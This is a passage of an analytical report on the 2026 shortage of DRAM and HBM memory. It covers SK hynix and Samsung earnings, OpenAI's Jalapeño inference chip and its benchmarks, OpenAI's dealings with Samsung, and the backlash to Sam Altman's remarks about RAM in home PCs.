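Samsung and SK hynix reported their third-quarter results in the three days before Altman landed in Korea. SK hynix reported first, on 28 October. Its quarterly revenue passed 100 trillion won for the first time and was more than four times that of a year earlier. Operating profit was four fifths of revenue, according to Hsiao (2026) in *SK Hynix's record quarter*.

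SK hynix told analysts that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. That description covers both supply secured under long-term agreements and demand still under negotiation. The agreements, with 14 large customers, account for more than 50% of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028, but SK hynix gave no contracted share for 2029. It considers the demand under negotiation very likely to materialize because it comes from customers' specific purchasing plans.

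SK hynix also said it would use the capacity outside the agreements flexibly, in response to the market, 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*. It couldn't do that if every chip already had a buyer, so up to half of its output in 2027 and 2028 probably has interested customers but no long-term contract. A newcomer with enough money could still get some of it. The exception is HBM for 2027, for which SK hynix has finished negotiating volumes and prices.

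Kim Ki-tae, the company's head of HBM sales, added, "Customers are requesting more than twice the volume we can supply", according to Jie. He was answering a question about HBM, so the remark may not hold for ordinary DRAM, and requests are weaker evidence of demand than orders.

Customers' designs are better evidence of a shortage. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), analysts asked SK hynix about reports that large customers, reportedly including Nvidia, were moving from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM stacks. SK hynix took this as a sign of scarcity. With 120 DRAM chips, a maker can build ten 12-layer stacks or fifteen 8-layer ones, enough for 50% more accelerators. Each accelerator then has a third less memory, unless each chip holds more. HBM4E chips should hold 4 GB each instead of 3 GB, so an 8-layer stack would hold 32 GB, compared with 36 GB for a 12-layer stack of HBM4. SK hynix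 has an obvious interest in this explanation, and shorter stacks are also easier to make. Still, a company designing an expensive accelerator would probably not choose less memory if it could easily get more.

Samsung reported on 29 October that it had sold all its HBM for 2027 at its target prices and that customers kept asking for more. Ten large customers had signed long-term agreements, and ten others were negotiating. Unlike SK hynix, Samsung applied "sold out" only to HBM and only to 2027. It did not say how much of its ordinary DRAM for that year was already committed.

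A year earlier, SK hynix had said its output was virtually sold out through 2026. The horizon has since grown from 14 months to more than three years.

HBM itself is about to become much more expensive. TrendForce forecasts that its average selling price will be 121% higher in 2027 than in 2026, according to Jie, who pointed out that part of this reflects a larger share of HBM4, which costs more than HBM3E. An average can rise a lot without any single product going up. Suppose HBM4 costs twice as much per gigabyte as HBM3E and its share of the gigabytes sold grows from 30% to 80%. With HBM3E at 1, the average goes from

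0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3

to

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8,

which is 38% higher. To reach 121%, each type would still have to become about 60% more expensive. The shares and the price ratio here are invented, but the shift is real. HBM4 already made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter, and SK hynix expected it to overtake HBM3E in the fourth.

TrendForce put the price of HBM4 in 2027 at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so the 288 GB of memory on a Rubin accelerator would cost between $6,900 and $12,700.

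### Rival buyers

OpenAI is competing for this memory with companies that have more money, some of which have been pursuing Korean suppliers for longer. Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Samsung's Jay Y. Lee in Seoul at the end of October 2025, and Nvidia signed letters of intent with SK Group in July 2026. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has also visited Korea. Both companies need HBM for the accelerators they sell, including those that OpenAI uses.

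Micron, the third supplier, offers little relief. It had allocated all its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025, and in March it began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin systems. Apple, which needs ordinary DRAM for phones and computers, was close to a multiyear contract with Samsung starting in 2027, according to a Maeil Business report that EconoTimes relayed in November.

The cloud companies are short of computing capacity in general. Microsoft said in late October that demand for its AI infrastructure exceeded what it had available, TechRadar reported. About three quarters of its $45.2 billion in capital spending that quarter went on short-lived equipment such as GPUs and CPUs, and higher memory prices had added considerably to the bill. Microsoft was also waiting for other companies to finish overdue data centers, a delay that more memory would not fix.

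In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to the most expensive tier of ChatGPT Pro because demand for its Astra model exceeded its capacity. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company was "pulling all the levers possible to sustain the demand". Elon Musk's xAI cut the usage limits of its Grok Bot, but Musk said it did so because the bot cost too much to serve relative to what it earned.

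None of this proves that OpenAI lacked memory in September. It could have been short of accelerators, electricity or finished buildings instead. But an accelerator can't ship without its HBM, and the number of conversations it can handle at once depends on how much HBM it has, so more memory would have helped with at least part of the problem.

### How long the shortage may last

The suppliers expect the shortage to continue for years. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Samsung, citing the combined views of several research firms, expects supply to stay tight in 2028. In June, Micron forecast that the shortage would last through 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 메모리 시장 '공급자 우위' 재확인…“2027년에도 부족”*, in the Korean newspaper ETNews.

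These companies know their order books better than anyone, but they also gain when customers believe them. A buyer who expects four more years of shortage will sign a longer contract at a higher price.

SK hynix's main argument to analysts was that supply may not grow in proportion to investment and new factories, because HBM takes more resources to make and shrinking the circuits no longer adds as many bits per wafer as it used to. This is consistent with the rising ratio of ordinary DRAM to HBM that Micron and Samsung describe. These limits explain why supply will grow slowly, but they don't show whether AI companies will still want as much memory in 2029.

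Price forecasts are more moderate. At a meeting in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce predicted that ordinary DRAM prices would rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. Counterpoint expected prices to stabilize around mid-2027. Neither firm predicted a fall. Because prices climbed throughout 2026, the 2027 average would still be about 45% above the 2026 average under TrendForce's forecast. Prices can also level off while memory remains scarce if buyers cannot pay more.

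That limit may not be far off even for the cloud companies. In August TrendForce expected their capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027, and memory's share of it to go from 47% to 68%. Taking spending in 2025 as 100, the forecast gives:

| | Total | DRAM and flash | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 198 | 93 | 105 |
| 2027 | 297 | 202 | 95 |

Spending on memory would more than double, while spending on everything else, including buildings, power equipment and the rest of each server, would fall by 9%. That would be odd during a building boom. Perhaps the companies will spend more in total. SK hynix expects total spending to grow by over 60%, which would allow spending on everything else to rise by about 9%. Otherwise, memory prices will probably have to rise less than TrendForce assumed.

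The industry's history supports the skeptics. Memory makers have repeatedly built factories during a boom, only for prices to collapse when the new supply arrived or customers stopped ordering. The last slump followed the pandemic, when people had bought all the PCs they needed and manufacturers were left with large stocks of unused chips. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, three years before it earned 83 trillion in a single quarter. Hsiao wrote that boom and bust was "for now" giving way to a business with contracts and limited supply.

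Double ordering makes such a collapse more likely. In a shortage, a customer that needs 100 units may order 100 from each of two suppliers, then cancel one order when the other arrives. If every customer does this, each supplier gets requests for twice what it can make, even when total supply equals what customers need. Kim's "more than twice" could therefore reflect either real demand or double ordering.

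There is no public estimate of how much of the current demand is double counted. SK hynix asks for deposits and other guarantees under its long-term agreements (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*), and customers who have paid a deposit are less likely to back out. Demand still under negotiation isn't secured this way. Stockpiling is well documented among PC companies, which are buying memory for 2027 while their sales weaken. At some point they will have enough and buy less than they use.

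If Samsung is right that money spent on new factories in 2027 will add little to output in 2028, most of the resulting chips will arrive in 2029 and 2030, when SK hynix still expects a shortage. SK hynix is hedging by building the shells of its factories in Yongin and Cheongju earlier than planned, since an empty building costs far less than an idle factory. It will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. The plan protects SK hynix from building too much itself, but it could still be hurt if its competitors do.

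Some of the new competition will come from China. EconoTimes reported in November that most of the country's planned memory capacity should become available within two years and could push down DRAM contract prices. CXMT has no measurable share of HBM sales, so the effect should come first in the ordinary memory used in PCs and phones. Data centers could benefit indirectly if PC makers bought more from CXMT, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could then move more wafers to HBM without leaving those customers short.

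When Cutress asked whether this was another cycle, Vaidyanathan said history suggested it was, but that nobody would know for about three years. His answer was more cautious than his industry's forecasts.

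## June to September 2026: OpenAI's own chip and its work with Samsung

OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June, during the shortage (OpenAI, 2026). Until then, the HBM it used came inside accelerators from Nvidia and other chip companies, which had to find the memory themselves. OpenAI now also needed HBM makers to set aside memory for Jalapeño.

### What Jalapeño is for

Jalapeño is an accelerator for inference. It isn't designed to train new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI designed the chip, and Broadcom prepared the design for manufacturing and supplied the networking chips. Celestica worked on the circuit boards and racks. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chip on a 3-nanometer process.

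OpenAI says it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, the point at which designers send finished plans to the factory. It believes this is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) started from the hiring of the first team in mid-2024 and counted about 16 months, which would also be very fast.

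OpenAI plans to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke in June of gigawatt-scale data centers "beginning in 2026", but Axios reported that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems this year. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually during 2027 and most of the chips to arrive at the end of that year. They say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, a tenth of a gigawatt. A second generation is well into development and a third is taking shape.

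### The August benchmarks

OpenAI published its first measurements of the chip on 25 August, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), and presented the chip at Hot Chips the same day. OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis. In the version it ran, each request has about 8,000 tokens of input (roughly a long article) and 1,000 of output (a page or two). The models, all with public weights, were OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5.

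OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which use Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra accelerators. It divided each system's output by the power rating of its accelerators: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño's figure comes first in the table.

| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, input and output | Shortest time to complete a request | Fastest output for one user, tokens per second |
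|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 | 1.03 s vs 1.80 s | 1,459 vs 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 | 1.65 s vs 5.99 s | 700 vs 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 | 1.56 s vs 5.31 s | 694 vs 182 |

Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt at its peak. OpenAI also published a lead of 104 times for DeepSeek R1, which is correct but not very informative, because it compares the two systems at the fastest speed Nvidia's GB300 could reach for one user. At that speed the Nvidia system served roughly one person for every eight or nine accelerators, and hardly anyone would run a data center that way.

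Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's lab but did not run the full benchmark suite, and OpenAI supplied the numbers. They also called the test easy. An AI agent may exchange hundreds of turns with a model, which puts more strain on the cache and on the software that directs requests, and OpenAI had no results for that kind of work.

The main comparison also ran Nvidia's systems without speculative decoding, which they usually use. In this technique, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it can produce up to eight tokens for one reading of its weights. With speculative decoding turned on for the GB300 but not for Jalapeño, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 fell from 1.7 to about 1.5 times per kilowatt, and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in speed, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).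 Jalapeño should also gain from the technique once OpenAI adds it.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reported that the gaps also narrow when OpenAI counts all the electricity a system draws, which is 1.18 kilowatts per Jalapeño and 2.55 per GB300 accelerator. Those figures alone would instead widen Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 by about 8%, so something else in that comparison must have been different.

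The bigger objection is that OpenAI tested Jalapeño against Blackwell and not its successor, Rubin. Nvidia was already shipping Rubin in August, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño's results with figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had published for Rubin in July. Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt, and the two were about level on output per dollar. Both chips had immature software at the time, so the order could change.

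### How Jalapeño uses its memory

Both ServeTheHome's record of OpenAI's slides and the SemiAnalysis article give the memory bandwidth as 15.4 terabytes (15,400 GB) per second, from HBM4. The slides list the capacity as 216 GiB. A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a GB, so this is 232 GB. It comes in six stacks of 36 GiB each. (Chip companies often write GB when they mean GiB, so comparisons with Nvidia's "288 GB" are only good to within that 7%.)

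Reading the whole memory once takes

232 GB ÷ 15,400 GB per second = 0.015 seconds,

or 15 milliseconds. When the memory is full of weights and caches that the model needs at every step, the chip can therefore take at most about 66 steps per second, which gives each user at most 66 tokens per second. A full Blackwell Ultra needs 36 milliseconds and manages 28. Rubin needs 13. OpenAI has chosen a chip that holds fewer conversations than Nvidia's but answers each of them more than twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra can. With speculative decoding, which OpenAI expects to make output three to five times faster, the 66 tokens would become 200 to 330.

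Jalapeño reaches 700 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1 with a single user, when most of the memory is irrelevant. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits each. Eight Jalapeños working together can read that in 0.15 milliseconds. The measured time per token was 1.43 milliseconds, nearly ten times as long, so reading weights can't take up most of that time.

According to OpenAI's slides, a rack of 128 chips could generate 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for each user without speculative decoding if bandwidth were the only limit. OpenAI acknowledged that the real system falls well short of this. Chips spend much of the time waiting for data from other chips or from distant parts of the same chip. OpenAI tried to reduce the waiting by dividing the chip into 64 slices, each with its own nearby portion of the HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

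Jalapeño saves a lot of electricity but barely reduces the amount of memory OpenAI has to find. Multiplying the benchmark results by the power ratings gives the work done per chip. At peak, a Jalapeño processed 17% fewer tokens than a Blackwell Ultra on DeepSeek R1 and 23% fewer on Kimi K2.5. But it has six stacks of HBM while the Nvidia chip has eight, so it processed 11% more tokens per stack on DeepSeek R1 and 2% more on Kimi K2.5.

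### Memory for a gigawatt

Shan and colleagues say that electricity, not money or floor space, currently limits OpenAI's data centers. If so, a more efficient chip would let OpenAI run more accelerators on the same power supply, and each accelerator needs its own HBM.

To estimate how much, suppose that each 700-watt chip accounts for 1,400 watts once cooling, networking and the ordinary servers are counted. The doubling is an assumption. Then one gigawatt runs

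1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,400 = 714,000 chips,

and they hold

714,000 × 232 GB = 166 million GB of HBM.

By the sums for DeepSeek V3, that would be enough for about 15 million conversations of 100,000 words each, all running at once.

The published power figures suggest how far off this could be. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack of 128 chips and the rack of ordinary servers that controls it together use about 160 kilowatts. The figure is 180 kilowatts when it includes the power a data center has to reserve for the servers, rather than just what they draw.

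| Basis | Power per chip | Chips per gigawatt | HBM per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's all-in figure (Tom's Hardware) | 1.18 kW | 847,000 | 197 million GB |
| Racks in use (Shan and colleagues) | 1.25 kW | 800,000 | 186 million GB |
| Chip rating doubled | 1.40 kW | 714,000 | 166 million GB |
| Reserved power, plus a fifth for cooling the building | 1.7 kW | 588,000 | 136 million GB |

Estimates from about 140 to 200 million GB are defensible. A gigawatt of GB300 systems, at 2.55 kilowatts per accelerator, would need roughly 40% less HBM than a gigawatt of Jalapeños, at 1.18 kilowatts each.

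Each server manages eight Jalapeños and also has 1,500 GB of ordinary DRAM, which adds 134 million GB per gigawatt in the middle case. That is modest by current standards. OpenAI's design has less ordinary DRAM than HBM, while Nvidia's Rubin racks have well over twice as much ordinary DRAM as HBM.

OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Broadcom is for 10 gigawatts. At 166 million GB of HBM per gigawatt, that would require 1.66 billion GB, or between 1.3 and 2.1 million wafers, depending on how much HBM fits on one. Samsung and SK hynix could make that many in less than two and a half months at the rate in the 2025 letters, 900,000 wafers a month. So a full-scale Jalapeño program doesn't explain that rate either, unless OpenAI had several such programs in mind.

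### Who supplies the HBM

OpenAI credited Broadcom and Celestica in its June announcement, but did not name a memory supplier then or in its August results. Korean press reports cited in TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026) suggest that Samsung is the supplier, and Shan and colleagues wrote that the HBM was "likely provided by Samsung".

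The most specific claim came in March, before the chip was unveiled. The Korea Economic Daily reported, citing unnamed sources, that Samsung planned to supply OpenAI with up to 800 million gigabits of 12-layer HBM4 in the second half of 2026, according to Reuters' *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (2026). Wang's *Samsung reportedly secures OpenAI HBM4 supply deal, shifts foundry capacity* cited the same newspaper for the claim that Samsung would be the only supplier.

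The 800 million gigabits equal about 100 million GB, or 2.8 million stacks, enough for 463,000 Jalapeños. At 1,400 watts each, those would draw about 650 megawatts, six and a half times OpenAI's next goal, and most of the chips won't exist until late 2027. The newspaper may have reported a ceiling ("up to"), or Samsung and OpenAI may have been planning a faster schedule in March. OpenAI could also be stocking up, as PC makers are. The figure is a reported plan, not a quantity delivered.

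### "Joint production and research"

On 9 September, OpenAI Korea held a press conference in Seoul for its first anniversary. Its general manager, Harrison Kim, said that one of the areas where the company had made the most progress with Samsung Electronics was "our joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing". Reuters reported that he did not elaborate. Samsung said it could not confirm information related to customers.

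Within hours, news coverage was describing this as a manufacturing deal. *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI* (Shaik, 2026) stated it as fact in the headline. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* had a more careful title, but the article said Kim had revealed a plan to move some production to Samsung's foundry, the business that makes chips designed by other companies. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had not explained Samsung's role. Korean coverage was more cautious. According to 张's *OpenAI自研AI芯片再进一步！与三星合作扩大，或从HBM延伸至晶圆代工*, the outlet MS TODAY considered it too early to conclude that Samsung had won a foundry order, since nobody had disclosed a manufacturer, a process or a volume.

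Kim's words could refer equally well to a foundry order or to memory. Samsung makes the base chips for its HBM4 stacks in its own foundry. *삼성전자, AI 메모리 '3대 전략' 공개…AMD 협력·엔비디아 칩 전시* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung is also developing HBM tailored to individual customers. Designing such memory for a later OpenAI chip would count as joint research and, eventually, as joint production. Samsung could also do the packaging, the step that joins the processor to its HBM.

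A foundry deal is plausible. Samsung already makes Nvidia's Groq 3, another inference chip, on a 4-nanometer process, and Anthropic has held early talks with Samsung about a chip of its own. A second manufacturer would make OpenAI less dependent on TSMC, where it competes with Nvidia for production lines and packaging.

The timing makes Samsung less likely to manufacture OpenAI's second-generation chip than its third. Engineers design an advanced chip for one factory's process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the physical layout. Bloomberg reported in August that the second generation could reach tape-out within months, so OpenAI had probably chosen its manufacturer well before Kim spoke. Neither company has said that it is Samsung. The third generation is early enough that the choice may still be open. For now, the simplest reading is that Kim meant memory, because Samsung's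 HBM4 is reportedly already in Jalapeño.

Kim spoke more plainly about supply in general. In answers published in Korean in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"* (안, 2026), he said OpenAI was working hard to secure what its future infrastructure needed, and that cooperation with Korean companies in the chip supply chain was a priority for his office. He also admitted that the Korean data centers were taking longer than expected, because the kind of data center OpenAI needed had changed since October 2025.

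On 30 September, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, gave the keynote at Samsung's AI Forum in Seoul. He talked about AI agents and about using AI to shrink parts of a chip design by around 10%, but not about joint production. 황 (2026), in *삼성전자 찾은 오픈AI "AI에 일 맡겨라⋯인간은 판단·검증"*, reported no foundry or supply deal.

### Samsung as a customer

Samsung buys from OpenAI as well. In June, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea would get ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All employees worldwide in the Device eXperience division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, would get them too. OpenAI called the rollout one of its largest business launches. It was a change of policy for Samsung, which had restricted such tools in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential code into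 ChatGPT.

Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* that Samsung's device division approved Google's Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude at the same time as ChatGPT. Nam also wrote that Altman was due in Korea the following week for talks with Samsung employees, so the idea of him speaking to Samsung's staff predated the October seminar by at least four months.

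Samsung SDS, another company in the group, resells ChatGPT in Korea and is the Korean pilot partner for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity program. Kim expected Samsung companies to be the first private users of OpenAI's security models in Korea. By the end of August, Korean organizations had about 28 times as many ChatGPT Enterprise users as a year earlier.

Samsung's spending on ChatGPT is too small to be one side of a trade for memory. If Samsung paid $60 a month for each of 200,000 employees (both numbers are invented, and probably generous), OpenAI would receive $144 million a year. The HBM for one gigawatt of Jalapeños would cost $3.7 billion to $6.8 billion at the HBM4 prices TrendForce forecasts for 2027. Samsung could also replace OpenAI's software with something similar from Google or Anthropic, while OpenAI has only three possible suppliers of HBM.

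A high-volume order for AI chips from Samsung's foundry would give OpenAI a better claim on scarce memory than a customer that only buys memory would have. Samsung has more demand for HBM than it can meet, but it wants large customers for its foundry, which is a distant second to TSMC. There is no report of Samsung and OpenAI discussing a foundry order in exchange for memory. But the possibility would be a good reason for OpenAI to talk to Samsung's leadership about more than one business at a time, and for Kim to mention production and research together.

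## October 2026: Altman's argument about memory in home computers

On 29 October, two days before he met Samsung's executives in Yongin, Altman annoyed many PC owners with remarks about memory. He made them on a podcast in which John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviews guests over beer. The episode page for *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) lists a discussion of computing capacity that begins after 25 minutes, and the remarks come about four minutes into it.

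Altman was discussing local inference, which means running an AI model on one's own computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*. White (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says its “terrible…”*, quotes his lead-in, in which he said that many people want local inference and assume "the problem is solved now" because they will run open-source models at home and data centers will no longer need so much hardware.

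He then said "from a global allocation perspective" it was "quite terrible" for everybody to keep so much of the world's scarce DRAM "sitting in their own computer" and use it 5% of the time. With supply so tight, he said, "You want maximum utilization in the cloud", though many people's intuition was the opposite.

So Altman was arguing against the idea that AI at home would make big data centers unnecessary. Several headlines left this out, including *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM* (Moon, 2026) on the technology site Engadget.

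### The argument in numbers

Written out, with one premise that Altman left unsaid, the argument is:

1. DRAM is scarce.
2. Memory in a home computer is in use about 5% of the time.
3. Many people share the memory in a data center, so it is in use much more of the time.
4. (Unsaid) Scarce memory should go where it does the most work.
5. Therefore AI work should run in data centers.

If a PC's 32 GB of memory is in use 5% of the time, an average of 1.6 GB is in use over the day. If the same memory were in a data center and in use 60% of the time, the average would be 19.2 GB, 12 times as much. The 60% is an assumption, since Altman gave no figure for data centers.

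Sharing memory among many users keeps more of it in use. Suppose 100 people each run a model 5% of the time, at random moments. On average five are active, and more than 11 are active less than 1% of the time. Memory for 11 users would therefore almost always be enough for all 100, and on average 45% of it would be in use. For 10,000 people, memory for about 550 would be enough, with 91% in use. Real people don't pick random moments, though, and they tend to be awake and at work at the same times. If demand in the busiest hour is twice the average, average utilization can't exceed 50% unless some users wait, and the advantage over a PC used 5% of the time falls to a factor of ten.

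Altman could have made a better argument from batching. Users of a data center share one copy of the model's weights, while each home user needs a separate copy. For example, if a small model has 20 GB of weights and each conversation needs 2 GB of cache, a hundred people running it at home need 2,200 GB in total. A data center could serve them with 20 + 11 × 2 = 42 GB, about a fiftieth as much, if no more than 11 of them used the model at once.

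The comparison also depends on the type of memory. A PC's memory modules don't fit into an accelerator, so critics can fairly say that taking memory out of homes would do nothing for ChatGPT. But PC memory and HBM are made from the same supply of wafers, so Altman's argument works only for memory that manufacturers haven't produced yet.

However, a wafer yields less HBM than PC memory. At Micron's ratio of three to one, the silicon for 32 GB of PC memory makes only 10.7 GB of HBM, which cuts the data center's advantage from 12 times to four. But HBM is much faster. Two PC modules move about 90 GB per second, while 10.7 GB of HBM3E moves about 300, based on 1,000 GB per second for a 36 GB stack.

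| What the comparison holds equal | Home PC, 5% of the time | Data center, 60% of the time | Data center's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigabytes of memory | 1.6 GB in use on average | 19.2 GB | 12 times |
| Wafers, counting capacity | 1.6 GB | 6.4 GB | 4 times |
| Wafers, counting bandwidth | 4.5 GB per second on average | 178 GB per second | 40 times |

Bandwidth is probably the best measure for generating text, because a model has to read its weights for every token. (A home computer with a good graphics card would do better than this one, since the card has fast memory of its own.)

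The second row depends heavily on the 5% utilization figure. Altman gave no source for it, and it would vary enormously between someone who asks a local model a few questions in the evening and a programmer whose AI agent works all night. The PC matches the data center on capacity at 20% utilization, or just under five hours a day. Even at 100%, it would deliver only half as much bandwidth as the HBM.

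### Memory that people already have

Sozinov, in *“Quite terrible”: Sam Altman says PCs waste the world’s limited DRAM supply*, objected that people need memory for games, everyday programs and multitasking as well as for AI. Altman's argument depends on the difference between memory people buy for AI and memory they would have bought anyway. His defenders can reply that he was only talking about local inference, but he did not separate the two when he spoke of memory "sitting in their own computer".

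Someone who owns a 32 GB PC for games can use it in the evening to run a model that takes up 20 GB, which requires no new DRAM. If she used ChatGPT instead, her own memory would be idle and OpenAI would need slightly more. Local inference is therefore the efficient choice for her, however rarely she uses it. But if she buys a new PC with 128 GB instead of 32 GB so that she can run bigger models, the extra 96 GB has no other purpose. If she uses it 5% of the time, Altman is right that a data center would get more out of the silicon.

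There are too few buyers like that to affect the shortage much. If 1% of the roughly 250 million PCs sold each year had an extra 32 GB for AI, the extra memory would total 80 million GB. The wafers used to make it could instead yield about 27 million GB of HBM, a sixth of what one gigawatt of Jalapeños needs. White took Altman to mean that demand for local computing was straining the memory supply. That demand can hardly be straining supply much at present, though it could if local AI became a standard reason to buy a PC.

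### Privacy, independence and OpenAI's interest

Utilization is also a poor measure of what something is worth to its owner. Most private cars are parked most of the day, but people buy them to have a car available when they need it. A local model is also available when its owner needs it, even without an internet connection, and the owner's documents can stay in the house. Nor can a company withdraw or change the model, or run out of room for new customers, as OpenAI did with its most expensive ChatGPT Pro tier in September.

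The best reply is that independence means using a weaker model. A 32 GB PC can't hold a model nearly as large as DeepSeek V3, which takes up 336 GB at 4 bits per parameter. For most people, a shared machine is the only affordable way to use one that large. Someone who wants a model to go through her medical records may still prefer a weaker one at home. Altman has since accepted that there is a trade-off. He told the news site Semafor in a November interview that the best use of limited memory "maybe is not the reason to make the decision", according to GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists…*.

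OpenAI would profit if people accepted his argument. Sozinov pointed out that the company publishes some open-weight models but mainly sells access to closed ones in data centers, and that local AI could make customers less dependent on its subscriptions. That's a good reason to distrust the unsourced 5% figure, but the arithmetic of sharing is the same whoever runs the servers. The argument applies equally to other cloud companies, including a small one that rents out access to a free Chinese model.

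Long before the podcast, Burch had suggested that OpenAI might be buying up memory to keep people from running AI themselves. Altman's remark shows that he considers running AI locally a wasteful use of DRAM during a shortage, but it doesn't show that OpenAI buys memory to prevent it. White overstated OpenAI's control of the market by writing that it "is allowed to" buy 40% of the world's DRAM. That figure comes from the letters of intent, which aren't known to reserve any memory for OpenAI.

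Altman also gave Collison a more hopeful reason for sending chips to data centers. According to White, he said that AI might make a discovery as important as the transistor or find large gains in efficiency, so everyone has "a shared interest" in how the world uses its limited chip capacity. White asked what the point would be if ordinary people couldn't own the resulting hardware. The possible benefit is also hard to compare with that of having a PC today, because nobody knows when such a discovery would come or how much memory it would take. Most of the memory in OpenAI's data centers presumably serves ChatGPT's users, who mostly aren't working on such discoveries.

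### The backlash

The remark spread quickly among people who had spent a year watching memory prices climb. In Gizmodo, McKay (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman* that he thought Altman was trying to become villain of the year, "with PC gamers in particular". The headline of TechRadar's *'He can pry it from my cold, dead hands'* suggests the readers' mood. On OSNews, Holwerda (2026) announced in *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM* that he was installing an old type of operating system on his 64 GB laptop, "just because I can". Such a system can use only about 4 GB, so the rest would sit idle. One engineer wrote a tool that emails Altman about the unused memory in the user's PC.

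Moore (2026) reported on 3 November that Elon Musk had joined in, saying "The people deserve to have their RAM too!" Musk is not a neutral party, because his company xAI also runs large AI data centers that need the same memory.

Altman responded on X on 4 November. He wrote "i actually do want the world to have tons of memory" and said he wanted people to put as much as they like in their computers. He also complained, with an expletive, that the quotation had been "taken out of context". PCWPlus' *Sam Altman végre megszólalt, miután mindenkit kiborított a RAM-okkal kapcsolatos megjegyzésével* reproduces the post.

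When Semafor raised the subject again, Altman called the remark "misinterpreted" but said "there is a true part of it". His complaint is partly right, because readers who saw only the headlines would not have known that he was talking about local AI. But early reports by Tom's Hardware and Notebookcheck, where Sozinov writes, did explain this, and the words that made people angry were Altman's own. GamesRadar+ quotes him as saying that "home tinkering is great" and that everybody should be able to buy a lot of RAM. He then repeated the argument more strongly, saying that in a shortage it would be best to share memory and have it "working 100% of the time". No data center could do that without making people wait, because it needs spare capacity for busy hours.

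### More memory for everyone

In the same post on X, Altman called for the world to "ramp up memory production" and said he had long argued for this. There is evidence that he had done so since at least the letters of intent of October 2025. More production would remove the conflict between homes and data centers, since premise 1 would no longer hold. TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals and says ‘I want you to have so much RAM’* called the solution unconvincing, and PCWPlus saw no tangible result from his efforts so far.

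Altman's argument has two problems: new factories take years to build, and data centers may buy the additional memory as well. DRAM output grew in 2026, but PC and phone makers still ran short. OpenAI's plans for many more gigawatts would add to the competition for memory. For home users to benefit, supply has to grow faster than demand from AI companies, which Altman is working hard to increase.

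Money shouldn't be an obstacle. Altman has predicted that the memory makers will each earn about $100 billion of free cash flow in a year, which is the cash left from their business after they pay for new factories and equipment. Based on their latest results, the two Korean companies seem likely to exceed that if prices hold.

SK hynix made an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would bring in $251 billion, or about $188 billion after tax at an assumed 25%. The company could spend $88 billion a year on factories and equipment and still have $100 billion left. For Samsung's chip division, which earned 106.5 trillion won, or about $81 billion, in the same quarter, the calculation is:

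$81 billion × 4 × 0.75 − $58 billion = $185 billion.

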